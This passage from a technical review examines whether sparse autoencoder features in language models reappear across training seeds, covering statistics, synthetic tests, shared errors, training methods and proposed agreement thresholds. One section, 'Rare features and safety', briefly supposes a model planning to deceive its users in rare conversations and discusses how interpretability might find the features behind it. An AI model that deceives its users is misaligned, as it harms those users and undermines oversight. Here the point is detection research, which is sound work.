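If all the variation comes from the runs, so that σ_e is zero, the mean score over the 36 pairs of nine runs has variance 4σ_a²/9. Someone who treated the pairs as independent would divide the variance of one score, 2σ_a², by 36 and get σ_a²/18. This is eight times too small, so the error bars would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.8. The 36 pairs contain as much information as 4.5 independent ones. If all the variation were specific to pairs, treating them as independent would be correct. Real data probably lie between these two cases.

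One practical remedy is the jackknife, which leaves out one whole run at a time and estimates the average's error from how much the average changes. In a trial with several groups, the organiser should leave out one whole group at a time.

Scoring against a fixed list avoids part of the problem, because each dictionary gives one result per feature. Gerasimov and colleagues can treat the number of times a feature reappears as binomial, provided the seeds are independent. But accordance and concordance are averages over pairs, so their error bars need the same care. The 75 comparisons used to calculate the concordance of 0.33 come from only 15 dictionaries and three groups.

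### The missing spiked sample

The parallel with chemistry is weakest in checking whether the answers are right. A chemist can spike a sample with a known amount of a substance and measure how much of it the method recovers. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a trial on Gemma could show that eight groups agree but not that they are correct.

Synthetic activations are the nearest substitute for a real model whose features are known, because the researcher chooses the features. Tests on them can expose serious failures. In one, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. But the result depends on how the researcher builds the data. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered the features of their small synthetic dataset almost perfectly. A good score on synthetic data is therefore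 weak evidence that an SAE will recover a real model's features.

A compromise would be to add an artificial direction to real activations, for instance whenever a particular word appears, and count how many dictionaries learn it. By varying the strength and frequency of the added direction, the organiser could plot a curve of detection probability like those chemists use. Because the added feature would be a single direction with a clear trigger, it would probably be easier to find than many natural ones, so failure to find it would be more informative than success.

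### Cost and existing results

Computing power is not the main obstacle. Song and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens in under two days on one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. At that rate, the costs would be at most:

| Version | SAEs | A100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, one material | 18 | 36 |
| Eight groups, one material | 48 | 96 |
| Eight groups, five materials | 240 | 480 |

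At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the largest version would cost about $23,000, and a second set of dictionaries trained with each group's own recipe would nearly double that. Song and colleagues' experiments were of a similar size. They trained 210 SAEs, covering seven designs with six settings each, using three seeds on Pythia and two on Gemma.

The choice of matching method matters more at this scale. Eight groups with five scored dictionaries each would produce 780 pairs per material. At three hours per pair, one-to-one matching would take one machine about three months. Scoring against the shared list needs only 40 comparisons, each much faster than a one-to-one matching.

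Published studies already cover much of the work that a single group can do:

| Part of the trial | Existing work | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Nine runs by Paulo and Belrose, 96 by Gerasimov and colleagues | Runs that also change the data order |
| Shared list | Built by Gerasimov and colleagues from their own runs | Scores for other groups' dictionaries |
| Blank sample | GPT-2 with random weights, tested by Gerasimov and colleagues | The same blank tested by several groups |
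| Known features | Several synthetic tests | One synthetic dataset tested by several groups |
| Differences between groups | None | All of it |

A pilot could use the trained SAEs that Paulo and Belrose have released. Two other groups could treat the published paper as the written method, train five dictionaries each on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, and compare them with five of the originals. Following the full method would take 8 billion tokens per SAE, 16 times as many as Song and colleagues used, and the original runs all share one data order. Even so, the ten new dictionaries would give the first estimate of concordance for SAE features.

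## What agreement between runs does and does not prove

If two training runs both recover a true feature, their latents for it must resemble each other. Suppose each latent has a cosine similarity of c with the true direction. The angle between the two latents is at most twice the angle between either latent and the truth, so their similarity with each other is at least

2c² − 1

For c = 0.95, this is about 0.81. Correct dictionaries of the same features therefore agree. But agreement doesn't prove that two runs are correct, because both can make the same mistake. Disagreement doesn't prove that either run is wrong, since each may have found true features that the other missed.

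### Agreement as a sign of recovery

On synthetic data, dictionaries that agree across seeds tend to match the true features. Choi and colleagues compared several SAE designs in 16 settings, which ranged from 3,072 equally common features to 12,288 features with very uneven frequencies. For each design and setting, they measured how well dictionaries from different seeds matched each other and how well they matched the true features. The correlation between these two scores was 0.90 when they compared directions and 0.99 when they compared activations.

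Song and colleagues saw the two scores move together during training in their small test with 16 true features. Both rose steadily for TopK SAEs. For ReLU SAEs, recovery peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63, and agreement between runs followed the same trend. A researcher who could see only the agreement would have known that something was going wrong. (This test had only eight dimensions, so the ReLU figures may be little better than chance.)

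These results support treating low agreement as a warning more strongly than they support treating high agreement as a guarantee. Much of the correlation probably comes from the contrast between easy settings, where most designs succeed, and hard ones, where they fail in a different way with each seed. Choi and colleagues' TopK SAEs also kept 60 latents active, the true average number of active features. Nobody knows this number for a real language model, and a wrong choice can affect every run in the same way.

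### Errors that every run shares

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied what happens when an SAE has too few active latents. Their smallest test had five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and one feature tended to fire with each of the other four. An SAE with two active latents per input learned all five features correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for those four features each absorbed part of the fifth.

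When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlation negative, the latents absorbed a negative amount of the fifth feature. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", just because the two subjects rarely appear together.

Mixing features in this way lowers the reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with five active latents had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The researchers also prove that when the SAE has fewer active latents than there are active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error. Training therefore moves away from it whatever the starting weights.

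Different runs probably make similar errors, although the proof doesn't show that they all arrive at the same wrong dictionary. Which features get mixed depends on which ones occur together in the data, and the data is the same for every seed. Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, often occur together, and every run learns the direction B + 0.5A in place of B. The runs would agree perfectly, with a similarity of 1, but each learned latent would have a similarity of only 0.89 with B. Running more seeds would not reveal the error.

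Choosing the sparsity that gives the highest agreement could make this error more likely. On GPT-2 and Pythia, TopK dictionaries agreed more when fewer latents were active. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the latents were most useful for predicting labelled concepts when about 200 were active. They also found that many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents. The best number may well be lower for small models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, so this risk has not been shown to affect the seed studies.

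High similarity between latents in the same dictionary is a second sign of trouble, and it can be measured without knowing the true features. Latents that have absorbed parts of the same features should resemble each other more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between latents, and in their synthetic test it was lowest at the correct sparsity. On real models, the curve of similarity against sparsity sometimes has a long flat stretch, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too sparse.

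Runs can also miss the same features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a synthetic test with 3,200 features, some thousands of times as common as others. TopK recovered 43% of them, and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Several runs could therefore agree well on the common features while all missing the rest, and comparing their dictionaries would not reveal what they had missed.

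### Partly random autoencoders

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstructions and by how useful and easy to describe its latents are. *Sanity Checks* tested whether good scores on these measures require learned features. It compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that kept some of their random starting weights:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
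- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors stay random, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds:

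| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a single latent predicts a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact about a subject but not others. For example, a successful edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French.

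The study also scored written explanations of 200 latents from each SAE. One language model described what made a latent fire, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The paper's claim that the random versions match trained SAEs is too strong. On probing, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the random version 0.66. Guessing scores 0.5, so the random version's gain over chance was more than a quarter smaller. Across two models and several layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Still, the soft-frozen version scored 0.68 on causal editing, even though each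 direction had to keep a similarity of 0.95 with its random start.

Comparing seeds should easily expose these versions. A soft-frozen latent that moved as far as allowed towards a feature would usually reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two such latents from different seeds, both moved towards the same feature, would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the usual cut-off of 0.7. Fully frozen decoders from different seeds would agree only at chance level.

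Agreement between two SAEs is evidence that they learned the same features only if their seeds differ. If both had the same frozen random decoder, their dictionaries would match perfectly even though neither decoder had learned anything. The shared-seed problem in Gemma Scope is a milder version of this.

The study also found that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training and 86% at the end. At the 5% mark, most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. This fits Liu's finding that reconstruction error levels off long before the dictionaries from different seeds agree.

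### Explanation scores and untrained models

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds, but many latents still had high explanation scores. A language model can evidently describe what makes a latent fire even if the latent comes from a network that has learned nothing. Text contains regularities, such as repeated words and spellings, and a random network passes some of them on. Comparing seeds revealed a problem that the explanation scores alone would have missed.

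On the trained GPT-2, stability and explanation score are related but far from interchangeable. A perfect explanation score was about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. But roughly two-thirds of the dictionary's unstable features (1,020) scored above 0.7, compared with about three-quarters of the stable ones.

A score of 0.7 may also be easy to reach. According to the paper's description of the test, at least 12 of the 14 passages for each feature were chosen because the feature fired on them. A model that answered "yes" every time would then score at least 0.86.

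The wording of the explanations differed more clearly than the scores. Gerasimov and colleagues counted how often certain words appeared in explanations that scored above 0.7:

| Word in the explanation | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 39% | 11% |
| starting | 28% | 5% |
| letter | 11% | 4% |
| phrase | 4% | 32% |
| expression | 1% | 6% |
| construction | 1% | 6% |

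Unstable features mostly respond to spelling. Typical ones fire on words that begin with "Tro" or contain "wr". Typical stable features fire on reflexive pronouns, or on phrases that express purpose, such as "so as to". After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only their explanations.

That test used equal numbers of stable and unstable features, but in the full dictionary, stable features outnumber unstable ones by about five to one. If GPT-5 made errors equally often in both groups, about two in five of the features it labelled unstable would be stable. Reading explanations could help a researcher choose which features to check first, but it couldn't replace a second training run.

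Explanations are more informative when researchers compare them between runs. Song and colleagues' ratings of matched latents suggest that similar directions usually have similar meanings. The ratings don't show that either meaning is correct, because two runs that mixed the same features together would probably produce similar explanations too.

### Features found in only one run

Some features that appear in only one run look convincing. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on a test where guessing would give 0.5. Its partner in the second dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and its explanation scored 0.56. In another pair, with a similarity of 0.27, the first latent fired on "the" and other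 common words in legal and formal documents. Its explanation scored 0.91, while its partner's scored 0.46.

Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs because the first explanation scored well and the second poorly, so the pairs are not typical. The average explanation score in these dictionaries was 0.72, and features shared by more runs tended to score higher. Still, a substantial fraction of the features found in only one of nine runs had high scores.

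A single run may miss real features, and it must if the model has more features than the dictionary has latents. The Supreme Court latent could then represent a real feature that the second run lacked room for. However, the experiment with the untrained model weakens this argument. A high explanation score shows that the latent follows a recognisable pattern in text, but the language model may not use that pattern. If the untrained model shows that explanation scores can mislead, the same scores can't prove that a feature from one run is real.

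A more convincing test would be to remove the latent's direction from the language model's activations and check whether predictions get worse only inside court citations. It would also help to check whether a group of latents in the second dictionary together carry the same information, which one-to-one matching would miss.

### Removing unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much unstable features contribute as a group. They set randomly chosen latents to zero, rebuilt the activations without them, and recorded the loss in reconstruction quality and the change in GPT-2's ability to predict the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often and usually less strongly. They repeated each test with ten random selections.

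Removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and made prediction only modestly worse. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. Firing frequency doesn't explain this. Stable features fire only about two and a half times as often as unstable ones, so the unstable features that were removed fired more in total than the stable ones.

This is good evidence that a typical unstable feature matters little for ordinary text, but it doesn't show that the feature is false. Low impact may itself cause instability, because the direction of a latent that contributes little hardly affects the loss, so different seeds can settle on different directions. The test also removed random selections of individual latents, so it didn't measure the effect on GPT-2 of removing the whole region of activation space that the unstable latents cover. That region is much the same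 in every run.

### Results that survive a change of dictionary

A conclusion drawn from an SAE might hold even if the latents behind it don't reappear. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make this claim about networks that solve physics equations. They trained three SAEs with 512 latents on each network and found an average similarity between seeds of 0.33 to 0.37. The activations have 128 dimensions, where the best match among 512 random directions would average about 0.27, so the dictionaries agreed little better than chance.

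Patil and colleagues then chose the latent that best tracked each physical quantity, such as the steepness of a temperature curve, and removed that latent's contribution from the network. They measured what share of the domain (the positions and times the equation covers) accounted for 80% of the resulting change in output. A smaller share means a more localised effect. The share averaged 32% for SAE latents and 59% for principal components, a standard way of splitting activations into directions. They conclude that this localisation is stable even though the latents are not.

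The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. First, the reported stability is across different physics networks rather than across SAEs trained on the same network, and the published procedure uses only the first SAE for this step. Second, the paper reports a spread across networks below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but the results it cites show spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those figures cover different physical quantities as well as different networks, so they can't confirm the claim.

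The comparison with other latents from the same SAE is also unclear. Under the paper's definition, a negative difference means the chosen latent is more localised than similarly active ones. The difference is positive for four of the six problems, yet Patil and colleagues treat positive values as a success. To test the claim properly, they would need to repeat the removal with all three SAEs for each network and compare where the output changes.

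Choi and colleagues' results on the image model CLIP make a better case. They tested how well the five most useful latents could identify image categories. Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.46 out of a possible 1, with a standard deviation below 0.01 over three seeds, even though their dictionaries had an average similarity of only 0.27. The latents differed between seeds, but the results supported the same conclusion about how much category information a few latents can hold.

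The soft-frozen SAEs did as well at causal editing as trained SAEs, although their directions were nearly random. An editing score can therefore be reproducible because many different dictionaries would give the same result. In that case, the score measures what researchers can do with the activations. It can support the claim that the model contains information about a category, but it is not evidence that a particular latent, such as latent 4,217, is the model's feature for that category.

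### Rare features and safety

The features most important for safety may be rare. A model might plan to deceive its users in very few conversations, and a feature connected with such plans would have almost no effect on average performance. If the feature fired on one token in a million, and removing it increased the prediction loss on that token by 10, a huge increase, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001. The masking experiment could not detect such a feature, so its results don't justify discarding every unstable latent.

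However, unstable features are not necessarily rare. Those in GPT-2 fire about 1,800 times per million tokens on average, and most of their explanations concern spelling, so they are less likely to include many important safety features. This doesn't rule out a few. The explanations came from two million tokens of web text, in which a feature that fires once per million tokens would appear about twice. That is too few examples for a reliable description, and web text may contain no examples of the behaviour a safety feature responds to.

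The larger danger is that no dictionary contains the feature. SAEs in the synthetic tests missed most of the rare features, and comparing runs can't reveal a feature that all of them miss. Training on text that contains many examples of the behaviour would probably help more than training more seeds on ordinary text.

Extra seeds can help find a rare feature if it appears in some runs. If each new dictionary has a 5% chance of containing the feature, it takes 59 dictionaries to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Anyone searching for dangerous behaviour should therefore keep features found in only one run as candidates. To find out whether a candidate matters, researchers would need to remove or amplify it in situations where the behaviour could occur and check whether the behaviour changes.

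## Training methods that raise agreement

Several groups have changed how they train SAEs so that different seeds produce more similar dictionaries. Most of their methods either restrict the directions a latent can take or make training more likely to reach the same solution each time. Another approach trains SAEs in the ordinary way and combines the results of several runs. The best methods raise the average similarity between runs above 0.8, but some of the reported gains could appear even if the SAEs had learned nothing more about the model.

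### Agreement by construction

A program that ignored its input and always returned the same list of directions would agree perfectly between runs. An SAE can approach this extreme if its design restricts the directions too much. For example, suppose every latent must have a cosine similarity of 0.84 with one fixed direction but is otherwise random. Any two latents would then have a similarity of about 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71, so every latent in one dictionary would match every latent in another at the usual cut-off of 0.7.

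The same arithmetic applies when runs start from the same weights, as in Gemma Scope. If each latent keeps a similarity of 0.84 with its starting direction, corresponding latents in two runs will have a similarity of about 0.71 (0.84 squared), even if training moves them in unrelated directions.

Random directions are a poor baseline for methods that constrain the dictionary, because they don't obey the constraint. Better controls are random dictionaries that obey it, the SAE's own starting weights, or the same SAE design trained on a language model with random weights. A gain in agreement is also more convincing if the new dictionaries improve on another measure, such as the recovery of known features from synthetic data.

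In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method called *mutual feature regularization*, which trains several SAEs in parallel and penalises differences between their dictionaries. They did this because, on synthetic data with 512 known features, latents that resembled each other in two ordinary SAEs also tended to resemble a true feature (correlation 0.63). But in some runs, each SAE also had about 15 latents that closely matched latents in the other SAE but did not match any true feature.

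High agreement between SAEs trained this way shows only that the penalty worked. A fair test would be to train several such groups from separate seeds and compare SAEs from different groups. As separate evidence for the method, Marks and colleagues report that their SAEs recovered more of the true features on synthetic data and had up to 21% less reconstruction error on GPT-2. But the GPT-2 SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens, so the advantage might shrink with a normal amount of training.

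### Directions tied to the data

An ordinary decoder direction can point anywhere, including where there are no activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Using every activation would take too much computation, so they group the activations into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centres instead. The relaxed version of their dictionary is

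D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is one direction, C contains the cluster centres, W contains the weights, and Λ is a correction that the researcher keeps small. Training changes W and Λ but not C.

They tested the method on the image model DINOv2 with 2,000 latents:

| Design | Average similarity between runs | Variance explained | Share along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.71 | 84% | 1% |
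| TopK | 0.54 | 90% | 1% |
| JumpReLU | 0.54 | 90% | 1% |
| Convex NMF (an older method) | 0.93 | 55% | 15% |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.93 | 89% | 17% |

The archetypal SAE matched the older method in agreement and reconstructed almost as well as TopK. This was the largest gain in agreement any of these methods achieved without a clear loss of reconstruction quality.

Some of the gain may still come from how archetypal dictionaries are constructed. The last column, calculated from the paper's stable rank figures, gives the share of the dictionary's total squared length that lies along a single direction. This share is 17% for the archetypal dictionary, so its latents are much more similar to each other than TopK latents are. That similarity raises the score that unrelated dictionaries would get, though probably not close to 0.93.

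The decoder's initialization is a bigger concern. In the paper's sample code, each latent starts at the cluster centre with the same index, so runs that use the same centres would start with identical decoders, and the seed could affect only the encoder. Computing the centres separately for each run and shuffling them would make the test fairer.

Another experiment suggests that the constraint does more than force agreement. Fel and colleagues made image collages from four objects at a time and trained SAEs with one latent for each kind of object. On DINOv2, the best latent for each object detected it with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. (Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of objects.)

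The method has not worked well on language models so far. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from it on text, and Choi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they could not get stable results.

### An order among the latents

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the latents a fixed order. Their SAE has to reconstruct each activation from its first latent alone, from its first two, and so on. The loss is a weighted average of the errors:

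L = Σ_ℓ p_ℓ ‖x − D_ℓ f_ℓ‖²

D_ℓ and f_ℓ include only the first ℓ latents, and p_ℓ is the weight given to length ℓ. Early latents must be useful without the later ones, so they should learn the most important features. Matryoshka SAEs have a similar loss but use only a few lengths, which leaves the latents within each group interchangeable.

The idea comes from autoencoders without a sparsity step, which find the best subspace but can use any axes within it. Under suitable conditions, the ordered loss leaves only one set of axes, the principal components. Wang and colleagues present a similar theorem for sparse dictionaries, in which the ordered loss recovers the true features from most to least frequent. Fixing the order adds little to agreement as researchers usually measure it, because ordinary training already finds the same features under the same ideal conditions, and one-to-one matching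 ignores their order. Any practical gain must come from another source, such as fewer blended features.

Ordered SAEs have had mixed results. On synthetic data with 100 features, ordering raised the average similarity between runs from 0.57 to 0.66 and the similarity to the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, the first 1,024 of 4,096 latents agreed more between runs than those of a Matryoshka SAE with random group sizes, but the dictionary as a whole agreed less. On Pythia 70M, the advantage disappeared after about 128 latents. Both language model tests compared Ordered SAEs only with Matryoshka SAEs, which had the lowest agreement of the seven designs Choi and colleagues tested on CLIP. Ordered SAEs also reconstructed their inputs slightly less accurately and needed more computation.

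Similarity between SAEs can be hard to interpret when they share starting weights. In one experiment, two ordered SAEs with the same starting weights had an average similarity of 0.8 even though they were trained on different text datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting positions.

HierarchicalTopK imposes a related constraint by requiring one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, 72% of its features were stable and it captured 87.6% of the variance. An ordinary TopK SAE captured 88.2%, but only 56% of its features were stable, so HierarchicalTopK's slightly worse reconstruction doesn't explain most of the difference in stability.

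### A penalty on the weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the squared size of the SAE's weights to the loss. When many dictionaries reconstruct the data about equally well, this penalty favours those with small weights. The decoder directions in the main experiments had a fixed length of 1, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder's weights.

The strict agreement rate on Pythia 70M rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, and the rate covers only those that survived. In the sparsest setting, 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the rate, from at most about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). The average similarity rose to about 0.7, which is below what Lim and colleagues got from ordinary TopK SAEs on the same layer.

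The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but the paper leaves that comparison for future work.

The effect also depends on the matching rule. On images of handwritten digits, the penalty raised the share of all latents that passed the strict rule from 2% to 13%, but lowered the share with a nearest-neighbour similarity above 0.7 from 48% to 43%.

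The penalty also seemed to make steering more reliable. Steering with a single latent had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But the test required latents with a valid explanation, which all 300 sampled latents from the ordinary SAE had, compared with only 185 of 300 from the penalised one. If the other 115 had all failed, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 8.0%.

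### Text generated by the model

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) change the training text instead of the SAE. They suspect that text unlike anything the language model has learned produces erratic activations, which SAEs trained with different seeds fit differently. To avoid such text, they prompt the model with only the start-of-document token, let it generate about 100 million tokens, and train the SAE on those.

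Training sparse autoencoders on text generated by the model they are meant to explain raised agreement between seeds on at least one model, compared with training on datasets of instructions and answers. On Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders from two seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own text and 13% to 22% when trained on three instruction datasets. Text generated by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%, which supports the idea that the text should suit the model. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text gave 71%, but so did two of the three instruction datasets.

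Ordinary web text usually did better:

| Model | Model's own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Training on text generated by the model itself gave lower agreement than training on the Pile for every model, and lower than training on FineWeb for every model except GPT-2. Cho and colleagues suggest that the generated text was less varied. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so the smallest differences mean little.

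The fall from about 55% to 9% across the Llama models is much larger than any effect of the text. It may partly reflect incomplete training, because the SAEs for the largest model used less than a third of the learning rate of those for the smallest, and only 50% more tokens.

In 12 of 18 tests, a simple classifier did best when it used activations reconstructed by SAEs trained on generated text. That advantage could justify generating the text, but it is not a gain in reproducibility.

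### Sparse coding for each input

Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with per-input optimisation, which avoids the encoder errors that may drive different seeds apart. For each activation vector, training takes three steps before it updates the dictionary:

1. It spends 30 rounds searching for a sparse set of latents that reconstructs the vector well.
2. It readjusts the strength of the chosen latents, because the sparsity penalty makes them too weak.
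3. It finds latents that are active together and point in similar directions, so that a penalty can push them apart.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on two image models and two language models, with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. The average similarity between runs was 0.84 for decoder directions and 0.78 for activations. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six other designs, but that average includes some weak designs. The gains over the best competitor on each score are only 1.9% and 13.3%, so the gain in activation similarity is the more important result.

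Per-input optimisation was not enough by itself. The table shows what each part contributed on Pythia 160M with 12,288 latents:

| Version | Average similarity | Variance explained | Dead latents | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation only | 0.29 | 69% | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With readjusted strengths | 0.84 | 92% | 0 | 3,191 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.30 | 72% | 8,652 | 239 |
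| With both | 0.81 | 93% | 0 | 0 |

Readjusting the strengths accounted for most of the increase in agreement. The similarity penalty lowered the agreement score slightly but removed the duplicates that had inflated it. The criticism that a method produces agreement by construction applies less to ConSDL than to most of these methods, because ConSDL also recovered the true features almost perfectly on synthetic data.

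ConSDL's main drawback is computing time. It takes 8 to 10 times as long to train as TopK and about 20 times as long to process new activations. At the measured speed, training the largest Pythia dictionaries on 500 million tokens would take about an hour and a half on one H100 graphics processor, compared with nine minutes for TopK, not counting the time to run the language model. This is practical for small models, but Choi and colleagues have not tested ConSDL on models with billions of parameters.

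### Pooling several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues keep ordinary TopK training and build a new dictionary from several finished runs. They merge the latents from all the runs, drop near-duplicates and estimate how likely each remaining feature is to reappear. They then initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 features most likely to reappear and train it for about 2 million tokens, or 0.2% of the length of an original run.

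The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly better on tests of explanations (0.85 against 0.82) and single-latent classification (0.67 against 0.66), but slightly worse on two tests that remove chosen information from the model. An SAE built from the features least likely to reappear did worse than one started from random weights after the same brief training. Reappearance is therefore a useful guide to which features matter for reconstruction.

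The pooled dictionary is highly stable partly because the researchers chose its features for reappearing. With few runs, this also favours features that reappeared by luck. For example, with four runs, a feature found in one run with a true reappearance probability of 0.5 has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three others. The brief final training also lowered some features' reappearance probabilities, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction. Comparing two pooled dictionaries built from separate sets of seeds would be a stronger test.

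Pooling requires several full training runs, though a modest number is enough for stable features to dominate. It cannot remove differences between research groups, which may have chosen different text or sparsity levels. It also discards features found in only one run, a drawback when searching for rare behaviour.

Changing how the loss weighs errors is a less promising alternative. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, because unstable features might lie there. This could reduce the share of unstable features, but it made reconstruction much worse.

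### Reading neurons directly

Researchers can avoid dictionary seeds by studying the model's neurons, which are the same for everyone who uses that model. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs and used them to trace circuits, the chains of internal steps that lead to an output. Their method uses gradients to measure how much a small change in each neuron would affect the output.

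This option looks better now than when SAEs became popular, because Cammarata and, separately, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic have since challenged the view that neurons usually mix unrelated concepts.

But agreement about which neurons exist is also perfect by construction, as it is for any fixed set of axes, including the raw coordinates of the activation vector. A better reason to study neurons is that the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so they are not an arbitrary choice of axes.

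Disagreement can also return when researchers interpret the neurons. Two teams might describe the same neuron differently because they used different text samples or different thresholds for when a neuron counts as active. Neurons also exist only in the MLPs, while most of the seed studies examined the residual stream. If a concept is spread over many neurons, researchers still need a way to group them, and a trained grouping method could make the results depend on the seed again.

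## What agreement rate would make a feature a finding

No single agreement rate can make an SAE feature a finding, because researchers use features to support different claims. Anyone with a copy of a direction can test whether adding it steers the model, without training another SAE. But even perfect agreement between dictionaries wouldn't establish that the model has no feature for some concept.

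### Existing pass marks

No standards body or research group appears to have set a minimum agreement rate for SAE features. The closest attempts concern circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) suggest resampling the prompts at least 100 times, finding the circuit each time, and measuring how much the circuits overlap. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They propose an average above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but stress that this threshold is tentative. In their tests on three language models, the average was 0.56.

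A Jaccard index of 0.8 is stricter than an agreement rate of 80%. If two lists of equal length share a fraction s of their entries, the index is

J = s / (2 − s)

Two lists of equal length must share 89% of their entries to reach a Jaccard index of 0.8. The 42% agreement rate that Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia 160M corresponds to an index of 0.27.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) proposes an agreement threshold for regulators. The EU AI Act requires companies to file technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account of one model. The study varied seven choices in how to find a circuit in GPT-2, all taken from published practice, and turned each resulting circuit into a standard statement. Under the proposed rule, the evidence is fit to file only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the analyses produce the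 same statement, depending on how much disagreement the regulator tolerates. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, while the second most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers.

Even the 80% version of this rule is fairly lenient. If 80% of analyses produce the same statement, two randomly chosen analyses both produce it 64% of the time and agree on a different statement at most 4% of the time, so about a third of pairs would disagree. At 95%, about a tenth would. Mahale studied only one model and one task, so the 41% may not be typical.

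Van der Ben and colleagues suggest testing the scores that language models give to written explanations of latents by changing one part of the scoring procedure and checking whether the same latents still score well. They consider reliability poor if the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the latents themselves, is below 0.50. Passing this test is a minimum condition for comparing scores, and it doesn't show whether a latent would reappear with another seed.

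Researchers are still asking for common standards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines based on expert consensus and for labeling work that does not meet them "largely uncertain." The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-dimension framework for evaluating interpretability claims and describes the field's standards as still evolving.

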